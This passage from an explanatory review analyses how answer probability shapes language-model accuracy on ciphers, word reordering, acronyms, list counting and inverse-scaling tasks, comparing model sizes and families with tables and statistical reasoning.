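Comparing Prabhakar and colleagues' three models doesn't show how the accuracy gap changes with size, because the models come from different developers and were all among the strongest of 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose strong models because they benefit from written steps on this task, keep to the format and rarely miscopy the coded letters. They plot the Claude and Llama results in an appendix, again without giving numbers, and describe the trends as similar to GPT-4's. They ran the regression on GPT-4 alone. The study therefore shows that the accuracy gap appears in models from three developers, but not which model has the largest gap.

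A larger model will probably make fewer mistakes on single letters, so it will have fewer errors to repair in likely words. That would shrink the main source of GPT-4's gap but might not close the gap. When GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly, its final answer was right for 81% of likely words and 38% of nonsense ones, combining the two ciphers. A larger model that decoded every letter correctly but joined them as GPT-4 does would still have a gap of about 43 points. This estimate comes from only 79 words and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

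A model that decodes letters more reliably might also learn to copy them unchanged in the last step. Kukreja and colleagues' finding that larger models copy arbitrary tokens more readily gives some reason to expect this. But a larger model may also have a sharper prior about which strings are words, which would make it more likely to treat "xcbrouw" as a mistake.

Llama 3.1 would be a good model for testing this because it also comes in a version with 8 billion parameters. Researchers would need to score the letters and the final word separately at each size. The separate scores could show a model improving on the letters even while the gap in its final answers widened, as it did for GPT-4 in rot-4. GPT-4 could decode almost nothing in that cipher without written steps, which left no room for a gap, but when it wrote out the steps it decoded half of the likely words and still hardly any of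 the nonsense.

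## Reversing, rearranging and abbreviating words

A cipher hides the words of the answer, so a model may get it wrong because it can't decode the message. In four other tasks from McCoy and colleagues, the answer is almost fully visible in the input, and the model only has to put the words or letters in the right order.

| Task | Example input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: put the words in the opposite order | paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True, | True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings. |
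| Article swapping: swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | It does not specify time a limit for registration the procedures. | It does not specify a time limit for the registration procedures. |
| Pig Latin: undo a playground code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay" | utbay isthay imetay | but this time |
| Acronyms: join the first letters of the words | lamprey insular turnkey esquire realist acetone luckier | LITERAL |

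The reversal test used the same ordinary, odd and scrambled sentences as the cipher test. For article swapping and Pig Latin, McCoy and colleagues built new sets in the same way, again with 100 sentences each. The acronym test had 1,000 items at each level of probability, and its answers were all real words, ranging from common ("STOPPED") to rare ("GAMELIN").

| Task | GPT-3.5, likely and unlikely | GPT-4, likely and unlikely | GPT-4's gap | GPT-4's log-odds difference |
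|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 74%, not printed | 97%, 53% | 44 points | 3.4 |
| Article swapping | 65%, not printed | 83%, 2% | 81 points | 5.5 |
| Pig Latin | not printed | 83%, 28% | 55 points | 2.5 |
| Acronyms | 39%, 18% | 76%, 67% | 9 points | 0.45 |

The journal version adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, but shows their accuracies on these tasks only in graphs. McCoy and colleagues report that output probability significantly affected all five models on all four tasks, except for Claude 3 on acronyms (p = 0.38).

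GPT-3.5's score on scrambled sentences is missing, but the raw gap in article swapping must have widened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 got 65% of the ordinary sentences right, so its gap was at most 65 points, compared with 81 for GPT-4. The minimum growth of 16 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 28. The log-odds difference may not have grown. GPT-4 got only two scrambled sentences right, and if GPT-3.5 got one right, its log-odds difference would have been 5.2, about the same as GPT-4's.

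For reversal, whether the gap narrowed or widened depends on a missing score, the percentage of scrambled sentences that GPT-3.5 reversed correctly. If that score was below 9%, the gap narrowed in both percentage points and log-odds. If it was between 9% and 30%, the gap narrowed in percentage points but widened in log-odds. If it was above 30%, the gap widened in both.

### Acronyms and the clearest narrowing

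The acronym test is the best-controlled of the four. Every input word and answer had seven letters and two tokens. McCoy and colleagues ranked 2,244 possible answers by their probability under GPT-2 and divided most of them into five groups of 400, leaving gaps between the groups. They always drew the input words from the most likely group of lowercase words, so only the probability of the answer varied.

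| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the most likely answers | 39% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the least likely answers | 18% | 67% |
| Gap | 21 points | 9 points |
| Log-odds difference | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Ratio of errors (unlikely ÷ likely) | 1.34 | 1.38 |

The gap fell by 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18. The log-odds difference fell by 0.62, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.91. These intervals are a little too narrow because they treat the 1,000 items as independent, when each group contained only 400 possible answers and some words must have appeared more than once. Even if each condition had only 400 items, the interval for the change in points would run from about 3 to 21, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

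GPT-4 made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on both common and rare words. The number of extra acronyms it got wrong because the answer was rare therefore fell by more than half, but the ratio of rare-word errors to common-word errors hardly changed.

Exact-match scoring probably accounts for part of the fall in log-odds. If mistakes on the seven letters were independent, GPT-3.5 would have got 12.6% of letters wrong in common words and 21.7% in rare ones, and GPT-4 would have got 3.8% and 5.6%. The ratio of letter errors in rare words to those in common words would then fall from 1.7 to 1.4, a much less impressive change that is only just outside the range of sampling error.

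The mistakes suggest that the letters weren't independent. GPT-4 wrote "GAMENIL" for "GAMELIN" and "UNCLERA" for "UNCLEAR", with two letters swapped in each. Neither answer is more common than the correct word, so these are not regularized answers like "own" for "owl". A model can use the spelling of a familiar word to correct the order of its letters, although GPT-4 didn't do so with "UNCLEAR". This is harder with a word that was rare in its training data. The effect would be a milder version of what happened with letter-by-letter deciphering, where GPT-4 corrected more of its mistakes in likely words.

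The acronym results meet most of the conditions for a convincing case that the gap narrowed. The gap fell in both percentage points and log-odds, and none of the four accuracies is close to 0% or 100%. The remaining condition is that the probabilities given to the correct answers follow the same trend, which the published accuracies can't show. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ in more than size.

Claude 3's result supports the same conclusion. Its gap was not significant, while GPT-4's 9-point gap was significant at p < 10⁻⁹ with the same number of items. A 9-point gap in Claude 3 would almost certainly have been significant too, so its gap in points was probably smaller than GPT-4's. However, this could be a ceiling effect if Claude 3 got nearly all the acronyms right, leaving little room for a difference.

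### Is it the input or the output?

Article swapping has the widest gap of the four tasks, but it is the hardest to interpret because a scrambled answer always comes with a scrambled input. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression can't separate their effects. The variance inflation factor measures how much this overlap adds to the uncertainty of an estimate. McCoy and colleagues treat values above 5 as excessive, and the values for both GPT models were above 10.

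To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues took the ordinary sentences and had the models repair misplaced articles in some versions of the task and misplace them on purpose in others, turning "even for a moment" into "even for moment a" or "even a for moment". The models did worst when the input was good English, though they should have done best there if the input mattered most. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% on the two versions with grammatical answers, and 57% and 5% on the two with ungrammatical ones.

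The direction of the swap doesn't explain this either, because swapping with the previous word produced both the highest and the lowest score. McCoy and colleagues conclude that output probability is mainly responsible for the gap. That is a fair reading, although the follow-up left out the scrambled sentences, on which GPT-4 had scored 2%. The follow-up also shows that ungrammatical answers can differ a lot in difficulty. "Even a for moment" was far harder to produce than "even for moment a", though neither looks much more natural.

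### The same sentences in both directions

The follow-up also gives complete scores for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so we can compare the two models on pairs of texts in which the answer is sometimes the ordinary sentence and sometimes its rearranged form. McCoy and colleagues report the same kind of scores for reversal. The gap in this table is between grammatical and ungrammatical answers, and the input is always the other text in the pair.

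| Rearranged form | Model | Ordinary sentence as answer | Rearranged form as answer | Gap | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words reversed | GPT-3.5 | 74% | 46% | 28 points | 1.2 |
| | GPT-4 | 97% | 86% | 11 points | 1.7 |
| Articles one word too late | GPT-3.5 | 65% | 23% | 42 points | 1.8 |
| | GPT-4 | 83% | 57% | 26 points | 1.3 |
| Articles one word too early | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1% | 31 points | 3.8 |
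| | GPT-4 | 62% | 5% | 57 points | 3.4 |

The raw gaps for reversal and late articles each shrank by about 16 points, while the other gap grew by 26. The growth and the reduction for reversal are both larger than sampling error would explain, but the reduction for late articles is slightly too small to rule it out. The apparent effect of scale therefore depended on which way the articles were moved.

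Most of that disagreement comes from differences in starting accuracy. GPT-3.5 rarely succeeded at putting articles too early, and GPT-4 wasn't much better, so the gap grew as GPT-4 improved at the reverse operation. When the rearranged form was easier, GPT-4 had already improved a lot on it and had little room left to improve on the ordinary sentences. In log-odds, all three changes are half a unit or less, with margins of error between 0.9 and 2.2, so the data are compatible with no change in sensitivity or with a fairly large change in either direction.

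Reversal is the cleanest of these comparisons because it is its own inverse. The model performs the same operation in both directions, so neither direction is inherently harder. But the input changes along with the output. When the correct answer is unlikely, the input is ordinary English, and if that is easier to process than reversed English, the table understates the effect of the output. McCoy and colleagues found no significant effect of input probability on reversal in either model, so the understatement is probably small.

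### Why shuffled sentences are harder than backward ones

One pair of results doesn't fit a simple rule that less likely answers are harder. GPT-4's accuracy was 86% when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence written backward, but 53% when it was a scrambled sentence. Yet GPT-2 gives the two kinds of answer almost the same average log probability, −140.6 for the backward sentences and −144.5 for the scrambled ones. That difference seems far too small to account for 33 points of accuracy.

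A better explanation may be that the scrambled sentences have more tempting alternatives. They begin with a capital letter, end with a period and contain the words of a sensible sentence, so they look like mistakes to be fixed. For one item the correct answer began "True, not was totally he pleased", but GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased", which moves one word and is slightly closer to English. A sentence that starts with "paintings." and ends with "True," doesn't look like it could be fixed that way.

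This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which accuracy depends on how much more likely the best competing answer is than the correct one. The prompt may have contributed too. In the test with scrambled answers, the worked example turned "everyone! morning, Good" into "Good morning, everyone!", which could suggest that the aim is to recover proper English.

Article swapping also had a worked example that ended in an ordinary sentence, and GPT-4 altered the text much more on this task. The instruction was to repeat the sentence and move only the articles. For one scrambled item, the correct answer was "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in." GPT-4 instead wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in," which moved verbs, added a word and dropped another. It made a smaller change to a grammatical but odd sentence, turning "he takes more in"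 into "he takes in more".

The 2% score is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can swap two words, because most of the task is copying and GPT-4 failed to copy strange text from its prompt. A prompt with a scrambled worked example would show how much of the failure came from misunderstanding the task. Some of the failure might disappear in a model that follows instructions more literally, even if that model were just as strongly biased toward ordinary English. OpenAI's reasoning-trained model o1-preview did particularly well on article swapping, although McCoy and colleagues still found a gap between likely and unlikely answers.

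### What makes acronyms different

The gap may be narrow for acronyms because the model has had practice with the rule. People often join the first letters of words, so a model has probably seen many examples. They rarely join second letters, and when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do that, with the same words as answers, its accuracy fell from 76% to 3%. GPT-4 had evidently learned the first-letter version well enough that the rarity of the answer made only a modest difference, but it hadn't learned a general procedure for picking out letters by position.

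GPT-4's grasp of the Pig Latin rule is similarly patchy. McCoy and colleagues invented a variant called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" where Pig Latin adds "ay". GPT-4 scored 39% when encoding into Pig Latin and 13% when encoding into Boar Etruscan, though only the ending differs. A model that had fully learned the rule, independent of familiar examples, would have little trouble with a new ending.

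Decoding Pig Latin also legitimately requires knowledge of English, because the code doesn't mark where the original word began. "Identstray" could be either "strident" or "tridents", so a decoder has to look for real words and sometimes use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. McCoy and colleagues accepted every possible decoding as correct, so this ambiguity doesn't by itself lower the scores. But looking for real words can also lead to errors. GPT-4 decoded "ustray" as "trust" instead of "rust", although "trust" would be coded as "usttray".

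Longer answers can also widen the accuracy gap, even when a model's dependence on probability stays the same. An acronym is two tokens long, while the sentences in the reversal test average about 20. Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong in likely answers and 2% in unlikely ones, with independent errors. Its accuracies would be 98% and 96% on two-token answers, a gap of 2 points, but 82% and 67% on 20-token answers, a gap of 15 points.

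But length alone can't explain why scrambled sentences are especially hard. Under the same assumption of independent errors, GPT-4's reversal scores imply about 20 times as many token errors in scrambled sentences as in ordinary ones. The ratio is about 7 for Pig Latin and only 1.4 for acronyms, treated as two-token answers.

The most likely explanation is that the tests used different kinds of unlikely answers. In the acronym test these were rare but real words, and there may be no common seven-letter word that nearly fits the same initials. A scrambled sentence, however, nearly always has a more natural arrangement. The cipher experiment by Prabhakar and colleagues supports this explanation, since GPT-4 got only 38% of the nonsense words right even after decoding all their letters. It produced 67% of the rare words in the acronym test, where it also had to find the letters.

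That comparison is only suggestive because it uses two experiments with different prompts. In a cleaner test, researchers would ask for acronyms that spell common words, rare words and nonsense, using the same lengths and input words. GPT-4's gap should stay small for nonsense if it was small because the model had learned the rule well, but grow if it was small because even the unlikely answers were real words. Researchers could also ask for reversals of lists of two or three words, which would leave fewer chances for mistakes.

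Without such a test, the acronym results are weak evidence that scale will close the other gaps. Acronyms were the only task where scale clearly helped, but they also had the shortest answers, a well-practiced rule and the least strange text.

### Copying unusual text in newer models

Plain copying requires no such rule, so it tests only whether a model can reproduce text it wouldn't expect. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus, using strings of 1,000 letters, all of them A or B. To make a string, the test repeats a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, then flips each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. It excludes combinations of block length and flip probability that would leave too few blocks intact. Each model gets 50 strings for each of the 16 remaining combinations, or 800 in total.

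A string with a 2% flip rate has about 20 letters that break an otherwise regular pattern. Each one resembles "owl" in the bridge sentence, because the surrounding text makes a different answer more likely. In these strings, the model's expectation comes from the earlier letters, whereas in "building a bridge of their own" it comes mostly from training. The strings are therefore useful for studying sensitivity to probability without any words, typos or grammar to correct.

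As the paper's title states, strong models still have trouble with copying, but their errors may not come from regularizing the string. A model that copies each letter with 99.9% accuracy would get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time, and a model can easily lose its place in a repeating string. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to check whether the errors restore the pattern at the flipped letters or whether the copy skips or repeats whole blocks.

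The test also does not isolate scale, because its three models come from three developers and ran with different settings. Gemini used a low level of reasoning, while Qwen had reasoning switched off. Running the same strings through several sizes of one open model family would be more informative. Kukreja and colleagues' results on copying give some reason to expect larger models to do better, but raising the probability of a token is much easier than reproducing 1,000 letters without a mistake.

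## Counting to common and uncommon numbers

Some numbers appear in web text far more often than others. For example, 30 is much more common than 29. When a model can't determine the exact length of a list, it will therefore tend to answer 30, which makes it more accurate on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29.

McCoy and colleagues tested counting on lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. Some lists repeated a single character, and others contained distinct words. They used C4, the web text they had also used for the ciphers, to estimate how common each number is. When GPT-4 counted letters, it was right on 29 of the 30 lists with 30 letters (97%) and 5 of the 30 lists with 29 letters (17%). The gap is 80 points, with a 95% interval from about 58 to 90.

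This pair is a striking example, so the typical gap between neighboring numbers may be much smaller. The 97% also overstates how well GPT-4 could count, because a model that answers 30 whenever a list looks roughly that long will get every list of 30 right without counting exactly.

### Frequency and size

Small numbers tend to be common in text, and short lists are easier to count, so either frequency or size could explain higher accuracy on small numbers. McCoy and colleagues checked which of the two accuracy followed more closely, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Accuracy generally rises with frequency and falls with size, so the table leaves out the correlations' signs.

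| Model | Items counted | Correlation with frequency | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Words | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | Words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 | Words | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | Characters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | Characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Frequency has the higher correlation in every row. Of the five models in McCoy and colleagues' journal version, only Llama 3's accuracy at counting words did not follow frequency more closely than size. Several models' accuracy also spiked at multiples of ten, which size alone can't explain, because a list of 40 is longer than a list of 39.

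Regressions that included both frequency and size gave a similar result for the two GPT models. Frequency had a highly significant effect for words and characters (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Size had a clear effect for characters but not for words (p = 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for GPT-4).

A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with frequency, regardless of how much it rises, so the increase from 0.74 for GPT-3.5 to 0.84 for GPT-4 doesn't show that GPT-4 has a larger accuracy gap. If a model's accuracy climbed steadily from 50% on the rarest number to 60% on the most common, its correlation would be 1, although the gap would be only 10 points. A model that always got the rarer half of the numbers wrong and the more common half right would have a gap of 100 points, but its correlation would be only 0.87 because so many of its scores would be tied.

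When GPT-4 counted words, the correlation of its accuracy with size also rose, slightly more than its correlation with frequency did. This may simply mean that its accuracy varied less erratically from one length to the next.

### A number and its four neighbors

McCoy and colleagues also ran a test in which the common and uncommon numbers had the same average size. They looked for numbers at least twice as common as each of the four numbers within two places of them. For instance, 30 would be compared with 28, 29, 31 and 32. They tested each common number on 100 lists and each neighbor on 25, so both groups had the same number of lists and the same average length.

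GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much more accurate on the common numbers than on the uncommon ones, whether they counted words or characters (p < 10⁻¹⁵ in all four cases). This is better evidence than the correlations are that something other than length affects accuracy. But the researchers plot the accuracies without giving exact values, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's gap was larger or smaller than GPT-3.5's.

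Even exact figures would need careful interpretation, because better counting can widen this gap. Suppose that the common numbers in the test are 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and consider three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy on common numbers | Accuracy on neighbors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 points |
| Always gives the nearest multiple of ten | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
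| Counts exactly | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model that rounds to the nearest ten estimates length much better than the one that always answers 50, but its accuracy gap is eight times as large. If a family of models progressed from always answering 50 to rounding as it improved, the gap would widen greatly before it disappeared. Researchers could follow that progress by recording how far each wrong answer is from the true count and how often the wrong answers are common numbers.

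The test also can't fully separate common numbers from round ones. A model might find multiples of ten easier because it counts in groups of ten, even if it were no more likely to produce frequent text. Numbers such as 24 would help distinguish the explanations, since 24 is probably common largely because a day has 24 hours.

### Three sizes of Qwen 2.5

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison of model sizes. The researchers gave several open models, including Qwen 2.5 at three sizes, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for only a number. The items included common words, rare words and random strings.

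Qwen often replaced an odd count with a nearby even number. The 32-billion-parameter version counted every list of 10 correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. When the researchers supplied the first digit of "11", the model assigned an 89% probability to 2 as the next digit and only 11% to 1.

The researchers measured the difference in accuracy between lists of 10, 12 or 14 items and lists of 11, 13 or 15. They also trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to read the true count from the model's internal state just before it answered.

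| Qwen 2.5 model | Correct answers | Correct counts from the probe | Even-odd gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 58% | 93% | 36 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 70% | 92% | 40 points |
| 72 billion parameters | 89% | 96% | 10 points |

The middle columns show accuracy on lists of common words, while the gap covers all five kinds of list. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, overall accuracy rose but the gap stayed about the same. The gap then fell by 30 points in the largest model, a change too large to attribute to chance. The largest model ran at lower numerical precision than the other two, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Part of the reduction may also be a ceiling effect.

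The probe was almost as accurate on the smallest model as on the largest. Information about the count was evidently available at every size, but the larger models were better at turning it into the right answer. Across the seven main models, the probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. Ait Hou and colleagues caution that the model may not use the information the way the probe does.

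One experiment on Qwen 32B suggests a bias toward even answers at the expense of odd ones. Rescaling the output of one late part of the network raised accuracy on even counts from 76% to 87% but lowered it on odd counts from 65% to 58%. Strengthening the prior in the Bayesian account would have the same effect.

However, this bias may have little to do with how common the numbers are. The number 12 is probably more common in text than 11, but 15 is probably more common than 14, so being even is only a rough proxy for being common. OLMo 2's wrong answers clustered on a few middling numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often numbers appeared in a sample of 50,000 training documents and found that the frequencies did not explain the clustering.

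Other families made different mistakes. When Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did better on even lengths, but the 9-billion version did better on odd ones, partly because it kept giving the same answer for longer lists and that answer was sometimes right. The narrowing in Qwen is therefore evidence about one family's bias and may not hold for models in general.

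### How tokens affect the count

Some counting errors may come from how the list is split into tokens. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tested strings of consecutive letters, which tokenizers usually merge into pieces of two to four letters. According to The Decoder, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by up to 80% depending on how the strings were divided. The models did best when each letter had its own token. When several letters share a token, the model may represent the total poorly, which gives the prior more influence.

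But more tokens don't in themselves make counting harder. In the experiments by Ait Hou and colleagues, random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven main models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Where newer models lose count

Newer models still tend to answer with round numbers once a list is too long for them to count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. They lengthened the row from one item until the model was wrong more often than right, and they call that length the model's counting capacity.

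The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. A model was nearly always right up to its capacity, but above that its accuracy collapsed within a narrow range. Answers that were off by more than ten were often certain round numbers that the model kept giving, whatever the true length.

On this test, lists of 1 to 100 items are easy for some newer models but still hard for many others. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, and GPT-5.5 reached 105 without reasoning, but the median for models released in 2026 was 56. If the McCoy experiment used these rows, Fable 5 should have almost no gap between common and uncommon numbers below 100, while a model with the median capacity could have a large gap in the upper half of the range.

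Capacity tended to rise with model size, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 103 models whose parameter counts are public. The pattern was less regular within families. Ministral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters had capacities of 19, 21 and 31, but Llama 3.1's capacity fell from 21 at 8 billion parameters to 16 at 70 billion. GPT-4, at 46, did no better than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, at 50. Small differences are weak evidence, because repeated tests of one model sometimes differed by 20% to 30%.

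A model with a larger capacity has the same problem at longer lists, where it may favor round numbers just as strongly. To test whether this preference weakens with model size, researchers could repeat the neighbor-matched test at list lengths near each model's capacity. Dai and Fan asked about each length only once in a typical run, so we can't calculate the accuracy gap from their results.

Some of the errors are unrelated to how common a number is. Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave answers that were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for a row of 297. A preference for common numbers is unlikely to cause this. The model made the same mistake when it had to write the total in words, so the error probably arose before it wrote the final answer.

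Models' tendency to give round numbers also depends on the question. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when they can choose any number, while models without that training don't. A number's frequency on the web therefore only imperfectly predicts how strongly a chatbot will favor it.

### Counting with written steps

Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with their reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero, with some models gaining a lot and others losing. Sixteen of the models ran out of tokens before they reached a clear limit, but quadrupling the allowance for those models raised the median change to only one item.

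Round numbers also appeared in the written steps. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 125 of them, the model listed items one by one but stopped at a round total that didn't match the number of items in the row. It was in effect counting its own list, and the prior could influence where that list ended. In 434 of the traces, the final number didn't follow from the visible steps.

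Rows of identical letters are unusually hard to count with written steps, because once a model has written "37", nothing in the row shows which letter was the thirty-seventh. McCoy and colleagues' word lists don't have this problem, because every word is different and a model can number each one. Written steps should therefore narrow the gap more on those lists than on rows of letters.

But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will count this way. Ait Hou and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 32B trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its even-odd gap was 39 points, almost the same as ordinary Qwen's 40, and it got only 45% of the common-word lists right, even though those lists had at most 15 words.

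## When a memorized phrase competes with the instruction

Three tasks from a 2022 contest often showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Each prompt contains the right word or states the fact needed to find it, and people easily get the answers right. The main obstacle for models is a more familiar answer that fits in the same place. Ciphers and long lists, by contrast, are hard for a model even when the answer is an ordinary one.

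This decline is some of the most striking evidence that scale can widen the accuracy gap. But the tasks measure accuracy only when the familiar answer is wrong, and measuring the gap also requires accuracy when the familiar answer is right.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, which invited the public to submit tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no higher prizes because no task met the criteria.

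Entrants had to submit results on several sizes of GPT-3, so they could see before entering whether accuracy fell as the models got larger. To avoid rewarding tasks that exploited some quirk of GPT-3, the organizers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Still, people chose the winning tasks because they expected a decline, so the results can show that larger models sometimes do worse, but not how often this happens.

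The three relevant tasks all ask the model to choose between two options:

| Task | Items | Example | Correct option | Familiar option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 936 | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy. | fonder. |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Repeat "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." (The copy has reached "follow".) | prios | priors |
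| Redefine | 1,244 | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 |

The Resisting Correction prompt first shows two ordinary sentences, each followed by an exact copy. Some items contain a typo, and others change a word in a famous quotation or make a singular plural. Redefine also includes words given the opposite of their usual meaning. Paid annotators checked at least 50 items from each task and agreed with the intended answer every time, so the instructions were clear enough for people.

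For each test item, the organizers take the probabilities that the model gives to the two options as the next piece of text, and rescale them to add up to 1. The model doesn't write an answer. Suppose a model gives "fonder." a probability of 0.6% and "heavy." 0.2%. After rescaling, these become 75% and 25%, and the model gets the item wrong. The remaining 99.2%, spread over every other possible continuation, doesn't count. Random guessing would score 50%.

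McKenzie and colleagues mention a limitation of Memo Trap. A model might give "fonder" a high probability as part of a longer sentence that does end in "heavy", such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy." They suggest adding a period to the options to rule this out. But the options in their printed example already have one, and if the other items do too, the problem should be small. The score for "fonder." is the probability of the word multiplied by the probability that a period follows it, so it would be low if the model gave a high probability to the sentence continuing. The limitation would matter more in a test that scored only the first word.

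### Results by model family

The contest results cover models from 2019 to early 2023. Memo Trap has the most consistent trend, with accuracy falling at every increase in size in most model families. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both still fell from above 50% at the smallest size to below 50% at the largest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM's accuracy fell from 54.6% with 1 billion parameters to 31.0% with 62 billion.

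GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. An early fine-tuned version of GPT-4 also scored below 50%. OpenAI gave the organizers no details about either model, so their accuracy can't be plotted against size. But their results show that a much more capable model could still do worse on this task.

On Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the odd word, and larger ones more often corrected it. Accuracy then partly recovered at the larger sizes of PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla. Among these families, only Chinchilla's largest model did better than its smallest.

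The decline on this task was steeper in two series of models with further training, one based on GPT-3 and the other on Anthropic's models. McKenzie and colleagues find this surprising, because the training was meant to make the models more helpful and better at following instructions. One possible reason is that training on human ratings may reward fixing typos, which people usually like. The Anthropic models may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained for dialogue and the test didn't present the items that way.

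The trends on Redefine are noisier, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the families started above 50%, and more than half ended at or below it.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes of Pythia model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. Larger models did worse on Memo Trap (p < 0.001) and better on Resisting Correction (p < 0.001), but size had no detectable effect on Redefine (p = 0.65).

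The improvement on Resisting Correction may come from models learning to copy. A model that can't yet copy reliably will get some of these items wrong regardless of which wording it expects. Accuracy could therefore rise with size at first and fall only once the preference for correct English becomes strong enough. That would explain why results differ between model families, which cover different size ranges. It also means the three tasks shouldn't be treated as measurements of the same thing.

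More recent tests have mostly varied factors other than model size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found little decline on the contest's tasks when reasoning-trained models reasoned for longer.

### The strong-prior explanation

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline on all three tasks to a strong prior. In these tasks, information from a model's training text conflicts with information in the prompt. The researchers argue that larger models use the training information more strongly, which makes them rely less on the prompt.

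A stronger prior doesn't have to mean a weaker response to the prompt, though. For Memo Trap, the two can be separated by comparing the model's preference with and without the instruction:

log-odds of "heavy" with the instruction = log-odds without it + effect of the instruction

Here the log-odds are for "heavy" over "fonder". Suppose that for a small model the terms on the right are −1 and +1.5. The sum is +0.5, so the model picks "heavy". For a larger model the terms might be −8 and +6. The instruction would then have four times the effect, but the sum would be −2, so the larger model would pick "fonder" and fail a task that the small model gets right.

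Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tested a method that can be used to check part of this account. It runs the model with and without the instruction, then boosts the words that the instruction made more likely. With the setting they used for Memo Trap, the method doubles the log-odds with the instruction and subtracts the log-odds without it, which gives the original preference plus twice the effect of the instruction. In the example, the larger model's total becomes −8 + 12 = +4, so it picks "heavy".

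They had the models write the missing word instead of choosing between two options, so 50% is no longer the score for guessing. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Family and sizes | Smaller model, normal | Smaller model, adjusted | Larger model, normal | Larger model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 and 30 billion | 32.5 | 44.5 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 and 20 billion | 22.5 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 57.3 |
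| LLaMA, 13 and 30 billion | 23.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 and 11 billion | 69.2 | 72.2 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

Every model improved. The smaller LLaMA model gained 33 points, so on at least a third of the items the instruction had made the right word more likely, but not enough for the model to choose it. This suggests that a prior was outweighing the instruction, rather than that the models had ignored or misunderstood it.

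The experiment provides less evidence about why size matters. Shi and colleagues also tested seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the benefit of the adjustment on Memo Trap grew with size. They suggest that larger models may depend more on their priors. But doubling the effect of an instruction also helps more when that effect is already large. A small model that barely responds to the instruction would gain almost nothing, however weak its prior. The trend is also inconsistent across families, since the gain was smaller in the larger GPT-Neo and LLaMA models.

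Without the adjustment, the larger model did better than the smaller one in three of the four families, although the difference for LLaMA was only 2 points. This suggests that the decline depends partly on the scoring, since a small model can get half the items right by guessing between two options but will almost never write "heavy" by accident. The finding doesn't overturn the contest results, which cover a much wider range of sizes.

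FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family in the table, did by far the best. But instruction tuning made the decline on Resisting Correction worse in two other series, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Why small models may do well

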